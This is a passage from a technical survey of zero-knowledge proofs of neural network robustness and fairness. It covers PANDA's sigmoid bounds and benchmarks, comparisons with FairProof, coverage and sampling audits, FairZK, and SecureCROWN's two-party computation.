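On any interval, a smooth function is lowest at one of the ends or at a point where its slope is zero. The gap has zero slope where the curve and the line have the same slope. On an S-shaped curve this happens at only two points, z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, which coincide if the line's slope equals the curve's slope at zero. It is therefore enough to check the gap at L, U, z₁ and z₂. The owner proves the curve's height and slope at these points by looking them up in public tables.

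The difficulty is that z₂ may lie outside the interval, where a valid line can pass below the curve. A direct proof would have to specify for each neuron whether z₂ is inside the interval, left of it or right of it. That would reveal something about L and U, which depend on the secret weights.

Zhong and colleagues replace the three cases with a single condition:

(U − z₂) · g(z₂) ≥ 0.

If z₂ is less than U, the first factor is positive, so the gap at z₂ cannot be negative. If z₂ is greater than U, the condition allows the line to be below the curve at z₂, which does no harm because z₂ is outside the interval. The verifier learns only that the product is not negative. Three lines for the sigmoid show how this works:

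| Interval | Upper line | z₂ | g(z₂) | U − z₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | through both ends of the curve, 0.190z + 0.500 | 1.07 | −0.041 | 0.93 | rejected |
| −2 to 2 | through the left end and touching the curve, 0.204z + 0.527 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.08 | accepted |
| −2 to 0.5 | through both ends of the curve, 0.201z + 0.522 | 0.95 | −0.008 | −0.45 | accepted |

The first line is the false bound from the discussion of certificates. The third line also goes below the curve, but only beyond the end of its interval.

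The condition is slightly stricter than necessary because it also requires a non-negative gap when z₂ lies to the left of the interval. This does not block honest owners, since Zhong and colleagues proved that every line CROWN selects satisfies the condition in exact arithmetic.

The check at z₁, however, is unnecessary. From left to right, the gap grows until z₁, shrinks until z₂ and then grows again. If z₁ is inside the interval, the gap there is at least as large as at L, where the owner has already checked it. An upper line therefore needs only three points, and the same holds for a lower line with the two sides exchanged. Leaving out the fourth point would save lookups at every neuron.

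The argument depends on the S shape, so it does not cover GeLU, which dips below zero before it rises.

### What PANDA achieved in tests

Zhong and colleagues ran each proof on a single processor core with up to 72 GiB of memory. They tried up to 100 claims per network and ran PANDA only on those that plain CROWN had certified. Most of the networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST. SafeNLP contains one network that rates the risk of medical queries and another that detects text written by robots, and LunarLander selects safe actions for a lunar robot. In the table, "drift" is the average difference between PANDA's quantised bounds and plain CROWN's bounds.

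| Network | Hidden layers | Activation | Claims proved | Proving | Verifying | Proof size | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 × 20 | ReLU | 97 | 22.8 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.02% |
| MNIST | 2 × 1,024 | ReLU | 98 | 101.6 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.03% |
| MNIST | 3 × 1,024 | ReLU | 100 | 226.1 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | −0.01% |
| MNIST | 3 × 1,024 | sigmoid | 97 | 327.5 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 2.48% |
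| MNIST | 3 × 1,024 | tanh | 99 | 333.9 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 6.33% |
| SafeNLP medical | 1 × 128 | ReLU | 54 | 23.0 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | −0.05% |
| SafeNLP robot | 1 × 128 | ReLU | 3 | 20.3 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | −0.29% |
| LunarLander | 2 × 64 | ReLU | 18 | 36.6 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB | −0.09% |
| Adult | 8 and 2 | ReLU | 1 | 34.9 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB | −12.60% |

The largest networks have four layers, counting the output layer, and 2.9 million parameters. On the ReLU version, plain CROWN takes 0.44 seconds. Proving the result takes about 500 times as long, and verifying the proof takes more than 20 times as long. A customer who could see the weights would get the answer sooner by rerunning the analysis, so the extra computation serves only to keep the owner's weights secret.

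In small networks, depth affects proving time more than width does. The proof for the Adult network, which has ten hidden neurons, took longer than the proof for the MNIST network with 20 hidden neurons and one fewer layer. For networks with hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, proving took 42 seconds with one hidden layer, 102 with two and 226 with three. These times grew roughly in proportion to the total number of steps in the backward passes, which was one, three and six. A ten-layer network of the same width would need 45 steps, which suggests about half an hour per claim.

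The counts for SafeNLP and LunarLander are low because of the limits of CROWN, not the cryptography. CROWN could certify only 3 of the 100 robot-detection claims and left the other 97 undecided. Branch and bound could settle some of those, but the owner would then have to prove a separate set of bounds for every branch.

### The comparison with FairProof

Zhong and colleagues also ran FairProof on the same kind of processor. They wrote its offline phase themselves because nobody had released the original software for it, and they checked their version against FairProof's published example.

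| Network | FairProof | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 8 and 2 hidden neurons | 66.0 s (9.2 s offline, 56.8 s online) | 34.9 s |
| MNIST, 1 × 20 | offline phase took 1,908 s; no online proof finished | 22.8 s |
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | offline phase unfinished after 12 hours | 42.6 s |
| MNIST, 1 × 1,024 | offline phase unfinished after 12 hours | 41.7 s |

On the smallest MNIST network, four of FairProof's five online proofs ran for more than an hour without finishing, and the fifth used more than 512 GiB of memory. The network has 784 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, so its input space can contain about a million polytopes.

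The Adult result is much weaker evidence because it comes from a single test. Proving time also doesn't reflect FairProof's smaller proof in that test (19 KB, compared with PANDA's 4 MB) or its faster verification (0.02 seconds, compared with 1.2).

The two systems also prove different things. FairProof reports a radius in straight-line distance, and only the projection step makes it smaller than the true one. PANDA proves a claim about a radius both parties already know, and it limits the change in each input feature separately. Having to fix the radius in advance matters little to an owner who can search for the largest provable radius in ordinary software and then prove only that one. But on a tiny network, FairProof's search may certify inputs for which CROWN's bounds are too loose.

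An owner could also use CROWN to prove individual fairness. One proof would cover every case if the region spanned all values of the sensitive features and the bounds were tight enough. Running CROWN separately for each combination of values would give tighter bounds, but the owner would again have to prove that the predictions for the combinations agree.

### PANDA's stated limits

Unlike Azkaban, PANDA does not guarantee that rounding never makes a false claim pass. Sigmoid and tanh networks have another source of error, because the four-point argument requires the exact z₂, but the tables contain the curve's values only at certain points.

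At 14 bits of precision, the measured drift stayed below 0.3% on every ReLU network. The largest drift on an MNIST network was 6.3%, for a network using tanh. The 12.6% drift on Adult comes from the only test at 8 bits, and Zhong and colleagues expect higher precision to reduce such errors.

PANDA proved every claim that CROWN had certified, so rounding did not block any of the true claims tested. Rounding might also let PANDA prove claims that CROWN would reject, but the tests could not reveal this because they left out all such claims. The drifts in the table have both signs, so the quantised bounds were presumably tighter on average than CROWN's on some networks. Running PANDA on claims that narrowly fail under CROWN would be a more informative test.

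The software in these tests does not keep the weights secret. For simplicity, Zhong and colleagues used versions of the cryptographic components that are not zero-knowledge, and they warn against using the program to protect a confidential model. They estimate that the zero-knowledge versions would multiply the proving time by only a small constant. Until someone measures this, 226 seconds is best read as a low estimate of the time needed for a proof that hides the weights.

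PANDA also leaves the architecture public, including the size of every layer, although an owner could disguise the sizes by adding dummy neurons and layers. Song and colleagues keep the customer's input secret as well by having the owner and the customer run CROWN jointly.

Finally, Zhong and colleagues warn that an owner could present certificates selectively. Someone who received the 54 proofs for the medical network could not tell that the owner had tried 100 claims.

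## From one region to a claim about coverage

Certificates are much stronger evidence about a whole network if the certified regions together cover a known part of the input space, or if someone other than the owner picked the inputs at random. These two approaches support different claims and take very different amounts of work.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
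| Local robustness | The prediction is the same for every input within ε of x₀ |
| Region statement | The property holds for every input in R |
| Coverage by volume | Regions with a proof fill at least a share c of the input space |
| Coverage of a distribution | An input drawn from the distribution has a probability of at least c of lying in a region with a proof |

A network with one input x between 0 and 1 is enough to show the difference between them. Let its output y be the three-neuron spike from the background section, which starts at x = 0.90, peaks at y = 2 and ends at x = 0.91. The network approves an application if y ≤ 1, so it approves everyone except applicants with x between 0.9025 and 0.9075.

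- The network is robust at x₀ = 0.5 with ε = 0.1, but the region from 0 to 1 is not safe.
- The region from 0 to 0.1 is safe, but it fills only 10% of the space.
- The regions from 0 to 0.90 and from 0.91 to 1 are safe and fill 99% of the space. If nine applicants in ten lie between 0.903 and 0.907, these regions still cover at most 10% of applicants.
- If 99% of applicants lie below 0.1, a single proof for the region from 0 to 0.1 covers 99% of the distribution and 10% of the volume.

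If every input in a region gets the same class, the network is robust at each input whose whole ball lies inside that region. Coverage by volume also limits how often inputs fall outside the proved regions, provided that their distribution is not too concentrated. If the regions cover a fraction c of the volume and the input density is never more than M times the uniform density, an input falls outside them with probability at most M(1 − c). For applicants spread evenly between 0.9025 and 0.9075, M is 200. With c = 0.99, the limit is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

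### Covering the volume

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) formally defines coverage as the total volume of a set of non-overlapping polytopes in which the property always holds, divided by the volume of all inputs with the property. Finding the full set of those inputs exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle such as 3-SAT, so tools usually estimate its volume by sampling. An owner can avoid the estimate by dividing by the volume of the whole input space, which is known. If the property holds in only half of the space, proofs for all of that half give 100% coverage by the first measure and 50% by the second.

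The simplest way to cover a space is to cut it into a grid. Suppose a network has six inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the owner cuts each range into ten equal parts. This gives a million cells, each a ball of the kind PANDA handles, with a radius of 0.05 around its centre. The cells overlap only at their faces, which have no volume, so the coverage is the number of proved cells divided by a million.

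PANDA took 36.6 seconds per proof on the small LunarLander network. At that speed, a million proofs take

10⁶ × 36.61 s ≈ 3.66 × 10⁷ s ≈ 424 days

on one processor core. The proofs are independent, so a thousand cores would finish in about ten hours. Each additional input multiplies the work by ten, and a network with eight inputs would need 116 core-years.

This calculation assumes that every cell has a proof. If the claim is that each cell has a single class, cells that the classifier's decision boundary crosses cannot pass. A flat boundary at right angles to one input crosses a full layer of 10⁵ cells, or 10% of the volume. Cutting those cells in half along every input produces 6.4 million smaller cells, half of which still contain the boundary, so coverage reaches 95%. Cutting them only along the input at right angles to the boundary achieves the same coverage with 200,000 pieces. The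 owner can search for good cuts in ordinary software and prove only the final set of boxes.

CROWN's linear bounds can help with this search. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses such bounds to find the part of a box where the property certainly holds. In the two-neuron example, CROWN's bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5, which is 75% of the square. The owner can then make a public claim about the box with x₁ between −1 and 0.5. CROWN's bound on that smaller box is about 2.14, comfortably below 2.5, so the proof succeeds. IBP produces only a single number for the square, which doesn't show where to cut it.

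Other methods accept a box after testing points in it. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) repeatedly cuts the space in half and returns boxes in which, with high confidence, at most a small share of the points are unsafe. Marzari and colleagues instead train decision trees on sampled inputs and take the boxes at the ends of the branches. They accept a box if

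n ≥ ln δ / ln R

random points in it all have the property. If less than a share R of the box has the property, it passes with probability at most δ. For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the rule requires 299 points.

These boxes can map networks that are too large for exact methods, but up to 1% of an accepted box may be unsafe even when the test has worked as intended. The error rate also applies to each box separately, so among 1,000 boxes that are each slightly less than 99% safe, about 50 would pass. Setting δ to 0.00005 gives 95% confidence about all 1,000 together, but raises the requirement to 986 points per box. A cell with a region proof has neither problem, as long as the analysis behind the proof is sound.

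Volume is the wrong measure of coverage for images. A ball of radius 2/255 around a 784-pixel image fills at most (4/255)⁷⁸⁴ of the input space, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹⁵. Proofs for a billion such balls would cover practically none of it, even though they might cover every image the network ever receives.

### Covering a distribution

The alternative is to estimate the fraction of inputs at which the owner can prove local robustness. The owner first commits to the weights. An auditor, acting as the verifier, then draws n inputs at random from the distribution of interest, and the owner tries to produce a proof for each one.

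Let q be the share of the distribution for which the owner can produce a proof. The draws are independent, so all n attempts succeed with probability qⁿ. If q is below 0.99, then 300 successes in a row have a probability of less than

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

Solving q³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives q = 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.9901. After 300 successes, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the uncertifiable share is at most about 0.99%. The 95% describes the test, which a network with less than 99% certifiable inputs passes fewer than one time in twenty.

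The number of proofs needed does not depend on the number of inputs, so 300 are enough for a network with six inputs or six thousand, although each proof takes longer on a larger network. At the LunarLander speed, the two approaches compare as follows.

| | Grid over six inputs | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| Proving time on one core | 424 days | about 3 hours |
| Verification time on one core | 17 days | about 7 minutes |
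| Size of all proofs | 5 TB | 1.5 GB |
| Result if every proof succeeds | The property holds everywhere in the space | At least 99% of the distribution is certifiable, with 95% confidence |

Both columns are best cases. CROWN certified only 18 of the 100 claims that Zhong and colleagues tried on this network, and a network with a certifiable share near 18% has no realistic chance of 300 successes. An auditor can allow a few failures by drawing more inputs. For the same 99% claim, allowing one failure requires 473 inputs, and allowing two requires 628. If failures are common, the auditor can report a lower share. With 300 draws, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that the true share is no more than 7 percentage points below the observed share.

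A random audit takes less work than the grid but gives a different kind of assurance. With the grid, a customer knows exactly which cells have proofs and can look up an application before sending it. After an audit, the customer knows only that most applications are certifiable and would have to request a separate proof for a particular one. The grid result also still holds if the mix of applicants changes, whereas the audit result does not carry over, because a network that is robust for 99% of this year's applicants may fail for most of next year's. The audit also cannot rule out rare disasters, and for an aircraft controller the dangerous 1% may be the encounters it was built to handle.

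The advantage over the grid in number of proofs disappears quickly as the required share of the distribution rises. Showing that 99.9% of a distribution is certifiable takes 2,995 proofs, or about 30 hours at the same speed. Showing it for 99.9999% takes about three million, more than the grid needs to cover the whole six-dimensional space.

When a formula for the distribution is available, an owner can combine the two approaches. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into safe, unsafe and undecided boxes, and refines the most probable undecided boxes first. The total probability of the safe boxes is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The method does not hide the weights, but an owner could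 prove the safe boxes in zero knowledge. If 99% of the probability lay in 10,000 of the million cells, proving those cells would take about four days on one core, and the 99% figure would have no sampling error. A formula may be available for sensor noise, but nobody has one for the distribution of medical reports or photographs.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Even a perfect classifier has inputs at which it is not locally robust. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary, unless the model is degenerate. This is because a series of steps shorter than ε can connect any two inputs in a connected space. If the network were robust at every point along the path, its prediction could never change, so all inputs would get the same class.

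A coverage target can be impossible to meet. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct boundary is at 0.5, every input within ε of 0.5 is non-robust. With ε = 0.01, these inputs make up 2% of the distribution, so a flawless network would fail a test for 99% coverage most of the time.

One solution is to require robustness only where the network is confident. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) measure the network's confidence at each sampled input and the distance from that input to the nearest one with a different prediction. They look for a radius ρ and a confidence level κ such that every sampled input with confidence of at least κ has a distance of at least ρ. With enough samples, inputs that violate this condition are rare in the whole distribution.

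Their guarantee holds for all pairs of ρ and κ at once, so one can choose the pair after seeing the sample. This requires more inputs. For a share of 1% and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 6,300 instead of 300, again regardless of the number of input features or classes. At PANDA's speed on the small network, proving all of them would take less than three days on one core.

The 1% refers to inputs that are both confident and non-robust, as a share of all inputs. If only one input in ten is confident, up to 10% of the confident ones may be non-robust. Blohm and colleagues therefore also use the same sample to estimate how common confident inputs are.

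*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) goes further in replacing individual guarantees with average ones. It starts from certificates that need hundreds or thousands of runs of the network per input, and accepts many inputs without them by using a substitute test that takes little compute. The method limits the probability of accepting a non-robust input, averaged over future data. The same idea could let an owner skip most zero-knowledge proofs, but an average is a poor promise to an individual customer, since a 1% error rate could still mean that all the errors fall on patients with one rare disease.

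### Why the inputs must be fresh

The formula qⁿ holds only if the network was fixed before the auditor drew the inputs. The share q then has a definite value, and each draw is an independent test of it. If the owner knows the inputs while building the network, the network may depend on them, and success on those inputs is no longer evidence about other inputs.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can pass a cryptographic audit on data its owner knew in advance, yet perform differently on fresh data from the same distribution. A commitment alone does not solve this, since it only guarantees that the deployed model is the audited one.

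Their remedy is to put the steps in a fixed order:

1. The owner commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws new inputs and sends them to the owner.
3. The owner proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on these inputs.

Luck and colleagues proved that this order turns any suitable test on a sample into a guarantee about the distribution, given a secure commitment scheme and proof system. Suppose an auditor checking ordinary accuracy wants an error rate of at most t and accepts a sample error of up to t + δ. An accepted model then has a true error rate of at most t + 2δ, except with probability 2e^(−2nδ²), where n is the number of inputs sampled. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.02, this probability is below 0.001. Halving δ to 0.01 requires 40,000 inputs to keep the same probability.

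A robustness audit can follow the same order, with local robustness proofs in step 3. The auditor should set the matrix C using the correct label where one is known. Otherwise, a network that gives the same wrong label across a whole region would pass.

The auditor also has to limit retries. A network just below the 99% line has an almost 5% chance of passing a 300-input audit, so an owner who could quietly repeat the audit twenty times would have about a 63% chance of passing at least once. The auditor can prevent this by recording failed audits and counting them against the owner. If outsiders need to be able to check the audit later, the random choice of inputs must come from a source that neither party can predict or rerun. Once the owner has seen the inputs, the auditor can't reuse them for a new version of the model.

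Grid proofs need none of these precautions, because the truth of a region statement does not depend on what the owner knew beforehand. If an owner trains a network specifically to pass on every cell of a public grid, the network still has the required property. Only inferences from a sample to a distribution require fresh inputs.

### Proving runs instead of regions

An audit takes much less computation if the owner proves only what the network outputs at each sampled input, not at nearby inputs. The random-sampling system in Han's thesis works this way. In tests on small synthetic networks, it distinguished fair models from unfair ones, and verification took the same time regardless of the network's size.

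Benchmark attestations apply the idea to published test results. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the model owner proves each prediction on a public dataset and attaches a hash of the weights as a commitment. Anyone can then check the claimed accuracy or bias score, and a later customer can demand a proof of inference against the same hash. The owner can return the customer's prediction immediately and produce the proof afterwards.

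The software accepts any model in a standard file format, including small language models, which no system for proving safety regions can handle yet. A full attestation for a simple digit classifier took up less than 100 MB. Publishing every prediction would let others train a copy of the model. The owner can avoid this by proving only the final accuracy figure, but that takes more computation.

As with any proof of inference, failures between the tested inputs go undetected, even if every input is close to one. For example, a network on inputs from 0 to 1 could be correct except for 100 narrow spikes, one every 0.01, each giving a wrong answer over a width of one millionth. Only 0.01% of inputs would give wrong answers, so 300 random runs would have a 97% chance of all being correct. But every input would be within 0.01 of a wrong answer, so if the owner had to prove robustness with ε =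 0.01, the audit would fail at the first input.

Testing random neighbours of each input would hardly help, because in this example the network is wrong on only about one point in 10,000 within a ball of radius 0.01. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, distinguish between showing that no damaging neighbour exists, failing to find one, and showing that such neighbours are rare enough. An audit with region proofs gives a lower bound on the truly robust share of inputs, because some robust inputs have no proof, while an audit with attacks gives an upper bound, because attacks can miss damaging neighbours. Mu and Lim observe that the gap between these bounds is often large.

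Proofs of runs are still the right choice for measuring averages. A hospital that wants to know how often a model misdiagnoses ordinary patients needs a fresh sample and correct labels, and region proofs would add little. Region proofs are needed when an adversary can search for isolated inputs where the model fails, or when a typing error in the input should never change the result.

### Global properties without regions

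Some properties of a whole network can be proved from its weights, without choosing any regions or test inputs. Group fairness is an example. Statistical parity compares how often a model gives a positive result in two groups, such as men and women:

|P(positive | group 0) − P(positive | group 1)|.

The direct approach is to prove the model's prediction for every person in a dataset. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) note in *FAIRZK* that this takes a great deal of computation and that the result may not hold for other data. They report that a sampling method by Franzese and colleagues reduced the number of proofs from a million to 7,600, but they estimate that the method would still take 343,000 seconds for LeNet, an image classifier with 62,000 parameters.

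FairZK instead derives a limit on the gap from the weights and two kinds of public statistics. For each feature i, these are the difference δᵢ between the two groups' means and the largest distance Δᵢ of any person's value from the mean of their group. A simple bound of this type for logistic regression, whose score is the sigmoid of a weighted sum Σwᵢxᵢ, shows the principle. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so the groups' average scores differ by at most

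¼ ( |Σwᵢδᵢ| + 2Σ|wᵢ|Δᵢ ).

The first term covers the difference between the group means, and the second covers the spread of people around those means. With one feature, a weight of 2, δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.1.

For deep networks, FairZK also needs the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Zhang and colleagues designed a proof of this norm whose proving time grows with the square of the matrix's width, rather than the cube as in the obvious method. They proved a fairness bound in 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters, about 16 times as many as PANDA's largest network, which took a similar time.

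The bound holds for any population that matches the statistics, so it covers people who aren't in any test set. But it limits only an average, and Zhong and colleagues consider such bounds weaker than local ones. Two groups with similar average scores can also receive very different decisions. If everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49, the averages differ by only 0.02, but with a cut-off of 0.5, everyone in the first group is approved and everyone in the second is rejected.

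Global robustness is harder to verify than local robustness because it concerns all pairs of nearby inputs, not just the neighbours of one input. Athavale and colleagues track two runs of the same network, using a third zonotope for the difference between them. In the two-neuron example, let two inputs anywhere in the square differ by at most ε in each coordinate. Analysing the runs separately shows only that z₁ lies between −2 and 2 in each, which allows a difference of up to 4. Tracking the difference directly shows that it is at most 2ε. ReLU never increases a difference, so y changes by at most 4ε, although the true maximum is 2ε.

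Athavale and colleagues allow for decision boundaries by requiring the same class for two nearby inputs only when the network is confident about both. An earlier definition also ruled out a change from a confident prediction to an unconfident one, and they found it too strict even for networks that seemed secure. Their tool, TwoSafe, handled networks with a layer of 500 ReLUs, networks with six layers of 50, and inputs with up to 561 features. The previous best method reached 15 ReLUs. The test networks included one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises a wearer's activity from motion sensors.

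TwoSafe needs access to the weights, and there does not seem to be a zero-knowledge version. Azkaban can already prove an ordinary zonotope analysis while keeping the weights hidden, so a similar proof for pairs of runs looks feasible, though it would have to cover three zonotopes instead of one.

Spectral norms may offer a method that needs less computation. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* defines a classifier that can abstain as globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other get different classes, not counting abstentions. To meet this definition, an owner could multiply the spectral norms of all the layers to get L, then have the classifier abstain unless its top score leads by more than √2 · Lε. Moving an input by a straight-line distance of ε changes the gap between any two class scores by at most that amount.

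The owner would prove the norms once, using FairZK's method, and then add a proof of inference and one comparison for each prediction. In the two-neuron network, both weight matrices have a spectral norm of √2, so L = 2, which is exactly the largest rate at which y can change. The bound is rarely this tight for deep networks. Ten layers with a norm of 2 each give L = 1,024 even if the output never changes that fast, and the classifier would then abstain on almost every input unless its developers had trained it to keep L small.

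## What hiding the model or the region gains, and what still leaks

A network's owner can convince outsiders that it is robust by publishing the weights, so that anyone can run a verification tool, or by showing them to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, runs the tool and reports the result. Both methods are simpler than a zero-knowledge proof. The proof combines strengths of both, but some of its apparent advantages are available without it.

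### What the owner gains by hiding the model

Hiding the model most obviously keeps competitors from copying its weights. A confidential auditor also protects the weights, as long as the auditor is honest and keeps intruders out. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that such auditors are rarely practical. The auditors need access to trade secrets, deep expertise in machine learning and strong security, and in many cases there is no candidate that both the company and its users trust. Financial auditing is a partial counterexample, because companies routinely open confidential records to outsiders when the law requires it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of the accounting and auditing industry at over $100 billion.

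Hiding the weights also protects the people whose data trained the model. The hospital in the opening example cannot publish its weights, and using an auditor would mean sharing them with another organisation. A zero-knowledge proof lets the hospital avoid both, but the model's predictions can still reveal information about its training data.

A model's owner can use the same technique to prove facts about the training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system in which the owner publishes commitments to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. A user can then propose any function of the two, such as a check for a copyrighted work, and the owner publishes the result with a proof. Audits cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. In principle, the function could be a CROWN run, which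 would link a robustness claim to a known training process.

Inside a proved region there are no damaging inputs to find, so keeping the weights secret adds no protection. Outside it, secrecy makes attacks harder, because an attacker with the weights can follow the gradient towards a damaging input. Anyone who can query the model can still search for one by trial and error.

The clearest advantage of a non-interactive proof over an auditor's report is that anyone can check it, even years later. Readers of the report have to trust the auditor because they cannot redo the work. Publishing the weights would also allow public checking, but the proof allows it without disclosing them.

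A public commitment identifies the same model to every customer, with or without a zero-knowledge proof about a region. An auditor could instead confirm that the weights match the commitment and name it in the report. Either way, the customer still needs a proof of inference to know that the committed model is the one running.

Scaramuzza and colleagues use Volkswagen's "defeat device" as a precedent. Volkswagen's diesel engines recognised laboratory tests and changed their performance during them. The committed network cannot cheat this way inside a proved region, because the property holds for every input there, whether or not it looks like a test.

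| | Zero-knowledge proof | Confidential auditor | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the weights | The owner | The owner and the auditor | Everyone |
| Who can check the result | Anyone | The auditor | Anyone |
| What customers must trust | The cryptography and the analysis | The auditor and the analysis | The analysis |
| How customers know which model is running | Proof of inference | Proof of inference | Proof of inference, or running their own copy |

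### Hiding the region from the public

An owner might also want to hide the region. It may reflect a confidential specification, such as the operating limits of an industrial controller, and attackers can use a list of proved regions to see where the proofs stop. Hiding it looks like an easy extension of *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), which let an owner hide the input, the weights or both behind published hashes when proving a single prediction. The owner would commit to R as well as the weights and prove that the property holds throughout the committed region.

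But this statement is true of every network, because R can be empty and a claim about every input in an empty set is always true.

In the IBP construction, an owner could exploit this by committing to an empty box. Suppose the owner of the two-neuron network commits to a box in which both inputs have a lower end of 1 and an upper end of −1. The formulas still give an upper bound of −2 for each hidden neuron, and ReLU turns both bounds into zero. The owner then obtains a valid proof that y ≤ 0, even though the real network outputs 2 at the input (1, 1).

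Shen and colleagues describe the same problem in hardware verification. If the whole logic formula is secret, a dishonest prover can add the contradictory clauses "p" and "not p" to it. The formula is then unsatisfiable whatever the circuit does, so a proof of unsatisfiability shows nothing about the circuit. To prevent this, they keep the circuit secret but make the property public. The prover must also show that the secret part is satisfiable on its own and shares only the agreed input and output variables with the public part.

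For a region, the matching check is a proof that R contains at least one input. If R is a box, the owner can prove that no upper bound is below its lower bound. But R could still be a single point, which would make the claim no stronger than a proof of inference, or it could contain only inputs that never occur in practice, such as medical records of patients aged 300.

The statement therefore needs a public minimum for how much the region covers. There are several ways to set one:

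- **Width.** The owner proves that every side of the box is at least w long, which takes one range proof per input.
- **Volume.** The owner multiplies the widths and proves that the product is large enough. With several boxes, the owner must also show that they do not overlap, or the same box could count twice. One way is to start from the whole input space and prove that each box comes from cutting a larger one in two.
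- **Share of a distribution.** An auditor draws fresh inputs after the owner has committed to the region, and the owner proves that they lie inside it. As in the audits described earlier, 300 successes in a row support a claim of 99% coverage.

The last of these is the most useful where an auditor can sample real inputs, since a region can fill most of the space and still exclude most customers. It also takes little work, because showing that an input lies in a hidden box takes two range proofs per feature. The owner proves the property once for the region and then adds 300 small proofs.

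Even with such a minimum, customers cannot tell whether the region covers their own inputs, just as they cannot after a random audit. The owner can prove to a loan applicant that her application lies inside the region, but each such proof reveals a little about the region the owner wanted to hide.

The benefit of hiding the region may not justify this. Take the one-input network from the previous section, which approves everyone except applicants between 0.9025 and 0.9075. If the owner publishes the safe regions, from 0 to 0.90 and from 0.91 to 1, an attacker can search for a rejected input in the gap between them, where half of random tries succeed, compared with one in 200 across the whole range. That difference matters if the owner limits queries, but an automated search with unlimited queries would find a rejected input in moments either way. Hiding the region makes the most sense when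 the audience needs only the coverage figure, as a regulator might when approving a model as a whole.

No published system appears to hide the region of a neural network proof from the verifier in this way. PANDA makes the input, the radius and the claim public. Berrang and colleagues likewise publish the specification and keep the system secret.

### Hiding the query from the owner

Customers may want to keep the region secret from the model's owner instead. For example, a patient may not want to reveal a medical record, and an auditor may not want a developer to see the test inputs. An empty region is not a risk here, because the person who needs the assurance chooses the region.

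Researchers in runtime verification, which checks a running system's outputs instead of analysing its design, have worked on this kind of secrecy. Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini warn in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (2025) that revealing the specification may defeat the purpose of third-party monitoring. In one of their protocols, the system's owner does not learn the specification, and the monitor learns only whether the system satisfies it. *Sharing The Secret* (2026) aims for the same two-way secrecy in settings such as a bank where an outside monitor has to check clients' transactions.

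A zero-knowledge proof alone cannot hide the region from the prover, because the prover has to know the statement being proved. Song and colleagues' SecureCROWN uses secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result from their private inputs without showing them to each other. The model owner supplies the weights, and the customer supplies the input x₀, the radius ε and the two classes to compare.

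Each secret number is split into two random-looking shares, one for each party, that add up to it modulo 2⁶⁴. Modulo 100, for instance, the shares of 37 could be 85 and 52. To add two secrets, each party adds its own shares. To multiply secrets x and y, the parties use shares of random numbers a, b and ab, which a trusted dealer has handed out in advance. They reveal x − a and y − b, which look random because a and b are, and use the identity

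xy = ab + a(y − b) + b(x − a) + (x − a)(y − b).

Each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone, because no term multiplies two numbers that are both still secret.

CROWN also treats neurons differently depending on whether they are always on, always off or unstable, and neither party may learn which case applies. Song and colleagues therefore use one formula for the slope of the upper line in all three cases:

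α = ReLU(U) / (ReLU(U) + ReLU(−L) + s),

where s = 0.0001 prevents division by zero. If U is negative, the numerator is zero. If L is positive, the second term vanishes and α is almost 1. For L = −2 and U = 2, α is almost ½. The parties carry out the same steps for every neuron, so the steps reveal nothing about its state.

To divide by x, SecureCROWN looks up a rough value w for 1/x and improves it with the Newton–Raphson formula w(2 − xw). Each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. If x = 4 and the first guess is 0.24, one step gives 0.2496.

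The constant s makes the analysis slightly unsound. With L = −2 and U = 2, the upper line reaches only 1.99995 at z = 2, where ReLU is 2. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this could change the result when the margin is very close to zero, and they leave a provably sound version to future work. The line is never more than s too low, so raising every upper line by s would close this gap, though rounding errors would remain.

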